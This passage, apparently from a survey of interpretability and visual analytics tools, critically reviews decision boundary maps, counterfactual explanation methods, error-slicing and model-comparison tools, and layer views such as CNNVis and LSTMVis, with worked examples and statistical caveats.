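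In *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) keep the basic map and add other views of the same plane. One shows whether training is locally stable, so users can see more than the predicted class. They demonstrate the views by using them to plan or prevent an attack that corrupts the training data.

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared the original maps, SDBM and DeepView and found that none consistently beat the others on all the study's measures.

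### One surface through the input space

In all three methods, the synthetic examples behind a map lie on a single two-dimensional surface, so the map contains no information about the rest of the input space. *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) examines this more basic limit in detail.

The reason is that P⁻¹ receives only two numbers and changes smoothly with them. For a small step h on the screen,

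P⁻¹(y + h) ≈ P⁻¹(y) + J h,

where J is a table of numbers with one row per input variable and two columns. A step to the right moves the synthetic example in the direction given by the first column, and a step upwards moves it in the direction given by the second. Every other small step is a combination of these two. The pixels together therefore trace out a curved sheet. For MNIST digits, which have 784 input variables, 782 independent directions lead off the sheet. A finer grid only adds more points on the same sheet.

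Existing inverse projections are built from smooth pieces. A function of two numbers could in principle cover a larger space, as some curves fill a whole square, but it would have to be endlessly jagged. To measure how close inverse projections come to flat sheets in practice, Wang and Telea took each point's 120 nearest neighbours and counted the PCA directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. The table gives the average counts for real examples and for the same examples after projection to the plane and back.

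| Data | Original examples | Original maps | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters, 100 variables | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Smartphone motion data | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST digits | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

DeepView seems to keep more of the variation, but its sheet is mainly more crumpled. The count for its map pixels averaged 2.20, and it fell to about 2 when Wang and Telea zoomed in on areas with high values. They used only two real datasets, but the argument from smoothness does not depend on the dataset.

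They also trained six classifiers on flower measurements with three input variables, so they could draw the complete decision zones in 3D and compare them with the maps. The sheets cut across the true boundary, and each map showed only the line where the two met. Maps of smooth classifiers still looked smoother than maps of jagged ones. But a decision tree had assigned two separate blocks of space to the same class, and only the original method's map showed both.

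A reader therefore can't count a classifier's zones on a map. The sheet may pass through only one of two separate zones, as with the decision tree. It may also cross a single zone in two places, which then look like separate islands of one colour, just as a flat cut through the arms of a horseshoe gives two patches. A large area on the map doesn't mean that the class takes up much of the input space, and two classes whose colours never touch on the map may still share a boundary elsewhere.

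A map can also change little while the classifier improves. In the 2018 paper, Rodrigues and colleagues drew maps of a digit classifier during training and saw little change after the tenth pass through the data. They concluded that further training added no value. Yet the accuracies printed with the maps are 91% after ten passes and 95% after fifty, so the later training removed almost half the errors.

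The original maps and SDBM use smooth sheets that lie some distance from the examples, which helps users see how a classifier behaves on unfamiliar inputs. DeepView's sheet stays close to the examples and connects them. *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, a follow-up study, confirmed that smoother sheets fit the data less well.

DeepView's sheet also changes with the classifier, which makes its maps of different classifiers hard to compare. The other two methods' sheets depend only on the data and their labels. In the 2018 paper, three classifiers of outdoor images shared one sheet. The most accurate, at 95% compared with 89% and 87% for the others, had visibly different zones in three places. The shared projection could not have caused these differences, so they indicated which kinds of images the classifiers disagreed on.

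### Moving the surface

LCIP, which Wang and colleagues presented in February 2026, lets users bend the sheet and move it through the input space. An encoder network condenses each example x into a code z of 16 numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the example from its code and its position on the plane. A third network is trained to predict the position from the code alone, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. As a result, the code mostly holds information that the projection discards. For MNIST, the position determined which digit appeared and the code determined the handwriting style.

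Most pixels have no real example and therefore no code, so the program interpolates one from the codes of the examples. This gives a fixed sheet like those of other methods. The user can then choose a position s on the plane and a real example as the target. With Δz as the difference between the target's code and the code at s, the new inverse projection at a position p is

P⁻¹(p) = Dec(p, z + α K Δz), where K = exp(−‖p − s‖² / 2σ²).

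Dec is the decoder and z is the interpolated code at p. The slider α sets how far the sheet moves towards the target, and negative values push it away. The slider σ sets how wide an area moves. When the target was a slanted 0, for instance, increasing α made digits all over the plane more slanted. Redrawing the decision map at each step would show whether the classifier can handle slanted handwriting.

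Wang and colleagues demonstrated changing decision maps only on synthetic data with three input variables and six classes. Pulling the sheet to α = 0.9 and pushing it to −0.8 showed the classifier's behaviour on both sides of the original sheet. On real data, they measured the method's reach by the number of directions in which points varied, which was about two for one sheet and about three for 50 sheets with different values of α. Each new target can add a direction, but a collection of digits varies in dozens, so users still have to choose where to look.

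Fifteen students and researchers tried LCIP for editing pictures of animals. All of them transferred a smile from one dog to another, but most could not transfer it to a cat. They found α fairly intuitive and σ less clear. The study did not include decision maps, so it did not test whether moving the sheet helps anyone understand a classifier.

### Projecting explanations instead of pixels

The sheet also depends on which lists of numbers P receives. In photographs of street numbers, for example, a light 2 on a dark wall and a dark 2 on a light wall have very different pixel values, so a projection of the pixels places them far apart. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, March 2026) replaces the pixels with Shapley values.

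A Shapley value measures how much one input variable contributed to the classifier's output for a given example. An exact calculation compares the output with and without that variable for every combination of the other variables and averages the differences. A small MNIST image has 784 variables and therefore about 10²³⁶ combinations, so Watkin and colleagues use an approximation designed for neural networks. Each image gets a list of Shapley values, one per variable, and t-SNE projects these lists onto a plane. NNInv then learns to turn positions on the plane back into ordinary images, and the remaining steps are the same as for other maps.

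The main quality measure is map accuracy, the share of examples that land on a pixel coloured for the class the classifier assigns them. Watkin and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, the street-number collection SVHN and four classes of the photograph collection CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats, deer and ships.

| Data | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, pixels | Map accuracy, Shapley values | Hours to compute Shapley values |
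|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% | 16 |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, four classes | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% | 5 |

The paper's text gives the MNIST figure for pixels as 95.8%, not 96.8%. Either way, map accuracy fell on two of the three datasets.

The gain on street numbers is large, and the generated images help explain it. With the pixel projection, NNInv reproduced the colours of the photographs well but often got the shapes wrong. In one case it turned a 2 into a 3, so the classifier judged the wrong digit and that pixel of the map got the wrong colour. With Shapley values, the generated images had duller colours but better shapes. The pixel map was therefore fragmented because of errors in the map, although it made the classifier look poor.

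On the CIFAR-10 photographs, neither method produced images that resembled the originals. The Shapley map gave far too much space to ships and coloured only 16% of the airplanes correctly, compared with 19% for the pixel map. Watkin and colleagues still prefer the Shapley map because its zones are less fragmented, and they argue that images farther from the data are good for exploring the classifier. That argument is weak for practical use, since the classifier's output on unrecognisable blurs reveals little about how it handles photographs. Neat zones may even make the map more misleading when more than half of the examples land on the wrong colour.

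The map also looks neat partly because Shapley values come from the classifier, so images that the classifier treats alike tend to end up together, much as in DeepView. Watkin and colleagues take the compact zones as a sign that the map agrees with the classifier's high accuracy. To support this, they would also need to show that a poor classifier gives a visibly worse map, but all three of their classifiers were about 90% accurate or better. They themselves note that maps are most useful for poor classifiers.

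Using fewer images can shorten the computing times in the table. With 10,000 street-number images, the calculation took about 3 hours and map accuracy was 86.2%, slightly higher than with the full set.

### From a street-number map to a repair

On the Shapley map for SVHN, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones. Watkin and colleagues looked at example photographs from these zones and found that some zones held light digits on dark backgrounds and others held dark digits on light ones. The 3s also had a third zone for grey digits. Anyone can verify this part of the finding by looking at the images.

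Watkin and colleagues concluded that the classifier treated light and dark 3s and 7s as different things. To remove the difference, they processed these digits with a Sobel filter, which keeps the edges in a picture and discards its overall brightness. They then trained a network on the modified data and report an accuracy gain of 1.3%. Rauber and colleagues had earlier seen a similar split in their plots of hidden layers and gained 0.65% by filtering all ten digits. Watkin and colleagues attribute their larger gain to using the map to identify exactly which classes to filter.

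If the gain is in percentage points, it amounts to about 340 more correct answers among the roughly 26,000 images outside the training set. That is too many to come from the choice of test images, which usually shifts accuracy by around 0.1 to 0.2 points. But retraining the same network from different starting weights also changes accuracy, and Watkin and colleagues report no repeated runs. The two gains also come from separate studies with different baseline accuracies.

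A more serious problem is that someone has to know a picture shows a 3 or a 7 before deciding to filter it. Watkin and colleagues do not explain how they treated the test images. If they filtered the 3s and 7s there too, any edge picture had to be one of those two digits, which could account for the whole gain. If they left the test images alone, the network should have done worse on 3s and 7s, because it had never seen ordinary ones in training. The reported improvement is therefore easier to explain if the test images were filtered, but nobody could apply such a filter in real use, where the digit is not known in advance.

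The 1.3% gain is therefore little evidence that the map led to a better repair. The smaller gain is more convincing, because a filter for all digits can be applied without knowing which digit an image shows. A fairer test of the map would be to add copies of the training 3s and 7s with light and dark reversed, leave the test images unchanged and repeat the training several times. Doing the same with two other digits would show whether 3 and 7, the digits chosen from the map, were the right ones.

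It is also uncertain whether only the 3s and 7s were split. Watkin and colleagues believe Rauber's team mistakenly saw the split in every digit because the dots overlapped. But both descriptions may be correct, since the earlier plots showed another network's activations and the new map shows Shapley values.

Decision maps can also guide the labelling of new data, which avoids the problem with the filter. In *Human-in-the-loop* (Benato, Grosu and colleagues, 2024), people label some examples by hand while viewing the classifier's boundaries, a program labels others automatically, and the classifier is retrained on both. Benato and colleagues report a significant improvement with little human effort on one toy dataset and one real one. That result is for manual and automatic labelling together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the maps.

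## Changing inputs, sorting errors and comparing models

Decision maps rely on synthetic examples, but users can also take a real example, change one of its values and run the model again. This works for any model that accepts an input and returns an output, because it needs neither a projection nor access to hidden layers.

### Editing an example

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source program from Google for this kind of testing. The user loads a trained model and a sample of data, and the tool draws every example as a dot. The user can click a dot to edit that example's values.

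Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool on US census records for 500 people. Two models, a neural network and a simpler linear classifier, predict whether each person earns at least $50,000 a year. The models disagreed about one person with capital gains of $3,411. The linear classifier predicted a high income, but the neural network's score for a high income was 0.336, below the usual threshold of 0.5. When the user raised the capital gains to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

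The tool can also find a counterfactual example, here the most similar real person for whom the model gives the other answer. It measures similarity by adding up the differences across all input variables. For a number such as age, it divides the difference by the variable's standard deviation. For a category such as occupation, it adds nothing if the two people match. If they differ, it adds the probability that two people picked at random would share a value.

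For the person with gains of $3,411, the nearest counterfactual was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This seems to contradict the first test, in which higher gains raised the score.

A partial dependence curve resolves the contradiction. The program sets one variable to a series of values, leaves the rest of the example unchanged and plots the model's output. It can also average the outputs over all n examples:

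PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with the chosen variable set to v).

The neural network's curve was high for large capital gains and low for small ones, but a gain of zero did not lower the prediction. About 90% of the people had no capital gains, so a zero is weak evidence about income. The linear classifier could only learn a steady rise.

These curves can mislead. By default, the tool computes ten evenly spaced points. Between $0 and $100,000 they are about $11,000 apart, so the curve can miss a dip at a few thousand dollars unless the user chooses a narrower range. Changing one variable alone can also create unlikely people, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. An averaged curve can hide opposite effects, since it stays flat if a change raises the score by 0.3 for half the people and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest.

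### Moving the threshold

A threshold turns a model's score into a yes or no. In the What-If Tool, the user states how bad false alarms are compared with misses, and the program finds the best threshold for the loaded data. It can also set a separate threshold for each group to satisfy a fairness rule such as demographic parity, which requires the model to give the favourable answer to a similar share of each group. Men in the census data have high incomes more often than women, so the program raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women.

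Users need to check how the program defines each rule. Equal opportunity usually means that the model finds the same share of truly positive people in every group. Wexler and colleagues instead describe it as a similar share of correct answers among the people the model labels positive.

### What users found

The published evaluation of the What-If Tool consists of three case studies. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples and a model already in production. The partial dependence curve for one variable was flat for every example the researcher tried. The researcher had expected this variable to matter, so they searched the code and found a bug that kept it from reaching the model in production.

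In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer traced this to code that swapped the first and last measurements. Ordinary error scores had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared both the training and test data.

Both findings are convincing because anyone can confirm a bug by reading the code. But the paper doesn't report how many other users looked and found nothing, so the success rate is unknown.

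The third case is harder to interpret. Students at MIT trained a linear classifier on records of more than 150,000 Boston police encounters to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they stopped. For many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer's ID number and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than age, gender or race.

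The tool's distance measure makes this result more likely. A difference in a variable with only two values adds at least 0.5 to the distance between two records, while a different officer would add only 0.002 if there were 500 equally active officers. The tool therefore shows a change of officer first whenever such a change flips the prediction, even if a change of gender would flip it too. The counterfactuals show that the officer's identity can change the model's prediction, but they are weak evidence that it is the most important variable.

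Wexler and colleagues originally hoped the What-If Tool would also reach journalists and activists. Because it requires a trained model and a dataset, its users turned out to have some machine learning experience. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) also notes that integrating the tool takes programming skills.

### Searching for a counterfactual

The What-If Tool can only choose among the examples it has loaded. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, construct a new example instead. For an input x and a desired output y′, their program looks for the x′ that minimises

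λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the model's output is far from the desired one, and the second is large when x′ differs a lot from x. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Changing a variable therefore costs less if it varies widely in the data. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few variables, which makes them easier to explain.

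A loan example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, shows the search at work. A bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 reaches 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short. The applicant could close the gap with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

Suppose the median absolute deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for balances. The higher salary is then at distance 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 and the higher balance at distance 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5, so the search recommends saving another $5,000. If the deviation for balances were $2,000, the higher balance would be at distance 2.5 and the search would recommend the higher salary. The recommendation depends on how other people's finances vary and does not account for which change is easier for this applicant.

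### Why people may be unable to follow the advice

The search also treats salary and savings as unrelated. If home-seekers save 30% of their salary, as Karimi and colleagues suppose, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to their savings. That raise, about 13%, is enough because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. The counterfactual used a raise of 33%.

Side effects can also make the advice fail. In another of their examples, a model predicts the yield of a rice paddy, and the counterfactual is a paddy on higher ground. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so moving there may not improve the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on the listed changes is sure to work only if no other input depends on the changed ones. They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort and calculating its side effects, but this requires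 a causal model of how the variables influence each other, which is seldom available in full.

Some counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, which was coded as 0 or 1. With a plain squared distance, the search for counterfactuals produced values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

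Programs can avoid many of these results by locking variables and limiting their ranges. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating such advice, fixes variables like age and can require that a person's level of education never falls. But a change within these limits may still not correspond to anything a person can do, and the bank may replace its model while the applicant is saving. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that such advice assumes neither problem will occur.

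A counterfactual can reveal how a model behaves even when nobody can act on it. If changing only a person's race changes the model's answer, the answer for that person depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the answer is independent of race, because there may be other ways to change the answer that do involve race.

### DECE

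Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, built the search into an interactive tool. It looks for several counterfactuals at once by minimising

L = L_valid + λ₁ L_dist + λ₂ L_div.

L_valid is zero once the model's answer has changed, L_dist adds up the distances from the original example, and L_div rewards counterfactuals that differ from each other. The program then repeats the search using only the few variables that changed most, with the others fixed, and rounds the results to possible values, such as a whole number of pregnancies. Users can lock a variable or limit its range. The search follows the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, so DECE works only for models that provide gradients and needs slightly more access to the model than the What-If Tool does.

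DECE also lets users test a rule about a whole group. In a demonstration with a diabetes model, the first rule was that patients under 40 with glucose below 100 are healthy. The model predicted that all 167 such patients in the data were healthy. DECE then let one variable at a time take any value, kept the others within the group's limits and found synthetic patients who met the rule's conditions but whom the model classified as diabetic. Many had a high body mass index. Others had a very high number of pregnancies or a blood pressure of 0, which probably stood for a missing measurement.

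After the user added limits on these variables and on family history, 86 patients remained and the search found no more exceptions. This supports the rule, but such a search can miss exceptions. The rule describes the model's predictions, which were wrong for about a quarter of test patients, so it is not medical advice.

A second demonstration used a credit model. The user compared men and women who had good jobs and savings and wanted to buy a car. The model approved all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women, so approval rates were almost equal. But the women were much closer to the decision boundary. To turn an approval into a rejection, the search had to raise a man's loan above 10,000 marks, while for some women it found rejections below 6,000.

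Cheng and colleagues used invented users in these demonstrations. The only outside evaluation was an interview study with three medical students, who had a 30-minute introduction and 20 minutes with the tool. Two found it easy to use, and one at first misread part of the display. Two worried about patients using it alone, because patients' knowledge varies so much. The study did not test whether the students drew correct conclusions.

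### From the confusion matrix to error groups

The confusion matrix is the standard display of where a model's errors are concentrated, which testing single examples does not show. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake, such as 3s classified as 8s. The matrix does not show how confident the model was or which examples it misclassified.

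Squares, a 2016 tool from Microsoft Research, gives each class a column in which small boxes represent examples. A box's vertical position shows the model's score, and its fill shows whether the example is a correct answer, a false alarm or a miss. In a controlled experiment, practitioners assessed performance faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. The comparison makes this better evidence than a case study, but the experiment tested how well people read the display, not whether they went on to improve a model.

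Both displays sort errors by class, but one cause may produce errors in many classes, and causes can be hard to define in text. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) examined ten papers that sorted language models' errors by hand. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The categories were also vague. When researchers in *Errudite*'s user study tried to reproduce a published category from its description, the groups they made ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

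Errudite uses written rules instead of hand labels. A user might define long questions as those with more than 20 words, and the program finds every match in the dataset, including questions the model answered correctly.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a model that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of their ten participants suspected that the model often chose the wrong entity (a name, date or number) of the right kind, such as another person mentioned in the paragraph. The program found 192 errors that fit this description, or 5.7% of all errors.

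| Questions | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The true answer is an entity | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains another entity of that kind | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of the right kind | 88% |

A competing entity lowers accuracy by only one point. Correct answers are always of the right kind, so the last condition removes only wrong answers, which makes the 88% figure less informative than it looks.

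To test the cause, Wu and colleagues replaced the words the model had wrongly chosen in the 192 paragraphs with "#". The model then gave the correct answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it chose the same place in the text, which now contained the symbol. Distracting entities therefore seem to explain about half of this group, or fewer than 3% of all the model's errors. However, the symbol also makes the sentences odd, which may have caused some of the changes.

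Participants who had believed the distractor explanation rejected or revised it after building similar groups. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) extends the method to models that identify relations between people, places and organisations in text. The researchers define a group by a rule, compare its error rate with the average and rewrite its examples to test the suspected cause of the errors.

### Searching for slices and avoiding false alarms

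SliceTeller automatically searches for slices of data on which a model performs poorly, whereas Errudite's users have to suspect a problem before they can write a rule. It shows the results in a matrix with one row per slice, giving the slice's attributes, size and accuracy. Pointing at a row opens a confusion matrix for that slice. The tool can also compare two models, and Zhang and colleagues used it to compare a standard hair-colour classifier with one trained to do well on its weakest groups. They evaluated SliceTeller in three use cases, two of them from real product development.

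A low accuracy in such a matrix may be due to chance. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of all test examples but on only 30 of the 50 in one slice. The slice's accuracy is 60%, and its approximate 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14,

or roughly 46% to 74%. The slice is almost certainly worse than average. If its true accuracy were 90%, a result of 30 or fewer would occur about twice in 100 million tries. But the size of the problem is uncertain, since the model may fail on a quarter of such examples or on half of them.

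Suppose a program checks 200 slices, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and flags each one whose result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It will raise up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average. It would flag a slice with 40 correct answers out of 50, because a result this low has a probability of about 2.5%. After a search through 200 slices, such a result is very weak evidence that the model has a real problem with that slice.

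A simple safeguard is to divide the 5% by the number of slices. Each slice then has to reach a probability below 0.00025. The slice with 30 correct answers easily passes this test and the one with 40 fails. Because this rule can miss real problems, many analysts prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. In the usual procedure, the program sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

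pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k / m.

It then flags the first k slices.

Some search programs include safeguards of this kind. Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), controls false discoveries. The system in *AutoSlicer* (2022) also uses hypothesis tests and spreads the work over many machines. The program in *FreaAI* (2021) reports a slice only if it meets a minimum size and is sufficiently unlikely to have arisen by chance. But a fixed probability limit for each slice doesn't account for the number of slices searched, so it lets through more false alarms as the search grows. SliceTeller's matrix doesn't correct for this either, but it shows the size of each slice, which helps users spot the smallest ones.

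Even a slice that passes a strict test may look worse than it is, because the program selected it for its low accuracy. Measuring it again on new examples gives a fairer estimate. The same statistical problem affects searches through the transcripts of AI agents, where users can define even more groups. Some apparent errors also come from wrong labels, as in the hair study.

### Comparing two models

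Two models with equal accuracy can fail on different examples. If each makes 100 errors on 1,000 examples, they may share all of these errors or none. Comparison tools therefore line up the models' answers example by example.

In the What-If Tool, each dot's position shows the scores from both models, so dots far from the diagonal are examples the models disagree on. Manifold, which engineers at Uber built for models in production, also starts with a scatterplot of two models' results. The user selects a group of examples, such as those that only one model got wrong, and a table shows how the group's input variables differ from those of other examples. These differences are clues to a possible cause, which the user still has to test, for example by changing the variable. Wexler and colleagues reproduced a Manifold-style error display in the What-If Tool, but Manifold has it built in.

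Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *VAC-CNN* that most comparison tools either handle only two models or show numbers without explaining them. Their tool covers 13 image classifiers and adds heatmaps of the regions each classifier relied on. Some of these heatmaps require access to hidden layers. In a preliminary evaluation, beginners found the tool easy to use.

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google released in 2020, applies similar methods to models that work with text. Users can edit a sentence or have LIT generate variants, compare two models or two versions of a sentence side by side, and measure performance on slices of the data. LIT can also display a model's internal information if the developer provides it. Its makers evaluated it through their own case studies, including one of a sentiment classifier and one that checked for gender bias in a model that identifies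 whom a pronoun refers to.

Chat models are harder to compare because many different answers to a request can be good. Developers often use another language model to judge pairs of answers, which produces thousands of scores. LLM Comparator, a 2024 tool from Google, helps them examine these scores by listing the paired answers, showing how often each model wins for each type of request and grouping the judge's reasons. When Google's researchers watched people who regularly evaluate models use the tool, some began by reading individual answers, while others looked for faults they already knew or started from the judge's reasons. The scores depend on the judge, so if it is biased toward long answers, the charts will favor the model that writes longer ones.

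### Comparing the code that language models write

Tests of coding ability usually measure whether a program works. *Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how models write programs that do the same job. Its tool, CLIC, covers ten language models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In each of two runs, every model wrote 1,000 Python programs for each of 22 machine learning tasks, for a total of 440,000 programs.

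CLIC counts how often each of the 500 most common words appears in each program. For any two sets of programs, it trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these counts, to tell which set a program came from. When the two sets came from repeated runs of the same model, accuracy on programs held back from training was about 50%, no better than guessing. Programs from different models were nearly always easy to tell apart. The repeated runs are a valuable control because they show that the differences between models are not just random variation.

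To see whether a difference depends on a single word, the program removes the most useful word, trains a new tree and repeats this for S steps. With accuracy(s) as the accuracy after step s, it computes

robustness = Σₛ |accuracy(s) − 0.5|.

Robustness was 1.11 between two runs of GPT-4o and 192.49 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so the two models differ in many words. A second measure, concentration, shows whether a few words account for most of the difference at each step.

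The user can click on a word to see the code around it. The word that best separated GPT-4o from GPT-5.2 was "exist_ok", a setting that prevents an error when a program tries to create a folder that already exists. It appeared in 21,922 of GPT-5.2's 22,000 programs and in only 20 of GPT-4o's. A search for the commands that create folders showed that GPT-4o almost never used them. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 is more cautious about writing files. The counts establish the habit, but they don't measure whether GPT-5.2's programs failed less often.

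Another comparison showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the "print" command about 22 times per program, far more often than OpenAI's o3. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the prompt, telling Claude to keep its output to a minimum, and generated a new set of programs. These used the command much less often, and the tree distinguished them from Claude's old programs with 100% accuracy.

The instruction also changed more than the use of "print". After the program removed that and other telling words, the old and new sets were still easy to separate, with a robustness score of 106.3, compared with 1.0 for two ordinary runs of Claude. The new programs were not especially close to o3's either, with a score of 174.3. Developers who change a prompt to fix one habit should check what else has changed, including whether the programs still work as well, which word counts don't measure.

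Longer programs also have higher word counts, so some of the differences may only reflect program length. A scientist who saw a demonstration suggested correcting for length, which Wang and colleagues leave for later work.

Three experts who had helped design CLIC explored it for more than six hours in total, and all three offered code from their own projects for future comparisons. After a demonstration at a seminar for more than 40 machine learning scientists, 35 filled in a survey, and most responses were favourable. However, the experts had a stake in the design, and the seminar audience had only watched the tool being used. The strongest evidence for CLIC is therefore the prompt experiment, in which a difference found with the tool led to a measurable change.

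## Views of units and layers in image and sequence networks

Comparing outputs can reveal that a model fails, but the cause may lie in its hidden layers. Researchers built CNNVis, LSTMVis, ActiVis and Summit between 2016 and 2020 to examine those layers. Each tool uses its own method to reduce what it displays, and tools for language models still use these methods.

### CNNVis

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a tool for convolutional image classifiers. The team designed it over twelve months with six deep learning experts, three of whom co-wrote the paper. CNNVis treats the network as a directed graph, with every unit as a node and every connection as an arrow towards the output, and then simplifies the graph in four steps.

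1. It divides the layers into blocks, which the user can expand. Each block ends at a pooling layer, a layer that shrinks the picture by keeping only the largest value in each small region.
2. It computes each unit's average activation for every class. With ten classes, each unit gets a list of ten numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the units with similar lists.
3. It finds the five image patches that excite each unit most and displays the strongest one. More important units get larger pictures, and the user chooses how to measure importance, for example by average activation. The user can also switch to a matrix of activations, with a row for each unit and a column for each class.
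4. It bundles the connections between groups. For each pair of groups, it averages the positive and negative weights separately, because weights of 0.8 and −0.8 would otherwise average to 0 and hide two strong connections. It then looks for sets of groups in neighbouring layers that all have similarly strong connections to each other, and draws each set as one bundle. Weak connections stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

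Units are grouped on the assumption that those with similar average activations have similar roles. This assumption can be wrong, so users can drag a unit into another group. One expert found a colour-patch detector in a group of stripe detectors and moved it.

That expert used CNNVis to study how a network's depth and width affect its performance. The expert compared a baseline classifier, which had ten convolutional layers and was trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with several variants, and looked for "impure" groups of units, which respond to image patches from different classes. Such groups are normal in early layers, where units detect stripes and colours, but in the last layers they suggest that the network has trouble telling classes apart.

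| Network | Test error | What the expert saw |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 convolutional layers | 11.33% | Only pure groups in the last convolutional layer |
| 7 convolutional layers | 11.94% | Many more impure groups in the last convolutional layer |
| 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% | Several successive layers with almost only positive weights |
| Four times as wide | 12.33% | Near-duplicate units in early layers |
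| A quarter as wide | 17.39% | Impure groups in the last convolutional layer, such as three trucks and a car |

The positive weights matter because each unit applies the function ReLU, max(0, z), to its weighted sum z. If the inputs and weights are all positive, z is positive too and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Two such layers with weights W₁ and W₂ turn an input x into W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, which a single layer could compute. The expert concluded that some of the 20 layers were redundant. But a redundant layer could leave accuracy unchanged, so redundancy alone does not explain why the error rose by more than three points.

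The expert could already tell from the training and test losses that the widest network was overfitting, meaning it had learned accidental details of its training images. The display added a suggestion about which layers to narrow. The paper does not report a network with only those layers narrowed, so the value of the suggestion is unknown. Knowing which network was on the screen may also have influenced the expert's search for impure groups.

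The second case study is stronger because it begins with an unexplained failure. Another expert had changed the classifier's output function and its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Training then got stuck at a loss of about 2.0. In a snapshot of the stuck network, the expert coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing and saw almost no change outside the top two layers. Colouring them by weight showed that most weights were negative. The activation matrix contained groups of units that output zero for every class, and their share grew towards the later layers.

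Each layer receives outputs from ReLU units, which are never negative, so negative weights produce a negative sum and the next ReLU outputs 0. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of −0.5 and −0.1 give a sum of −1.3 and an output of 0. A unit that outputs 0 for every training image gets no updates to its weights, so training can't make it active again. Before each ReLU, the expert added batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained successfully and reached an average error of 9.43%.

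The difference between 11.33% and 9.43% is not all due to CNNVis, because the repaired network also had a different loss, and batch normalization often improves networks that train without trouble. The tool contributed the diagnosis, after the expert had printed out debugging information, made many unsuccessful attempts and given up. The account comes from a member of the design team, but others can check the explanation against the weights and activations. CNNVis shows only one snapshot at a time, and the experts asked for it to connect to training in progress.

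### LSTMVis

At each word xₜ, a recurrent network updates a list of numbers, hₜ, from the word and the previous list:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁).

A recurrent language model uses a list of numbers, hₜ, to predict the next word. Each number is a hidden state, and its value can rise or fall as the network reads. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for finding out what these changes represent. The tool works with recurrent networks in general, including LSTMs, a type that can retain information for longer.

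LSTMVis draws each hidden state as a line above the text. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold ℓ. The tool finds the set S₁ of hidden states that stay at or above ℓ throughout the phrase. The user can also require these states to be below ℓ just before or after the phrase, which leaves only those that switch on and off with it.

The program then searches a large collection of text for other passages with the same pattern. For a passage from position a to position b, it finds

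S₂ = {c : hₜ,c ≥ ℓ for every t from a to b},

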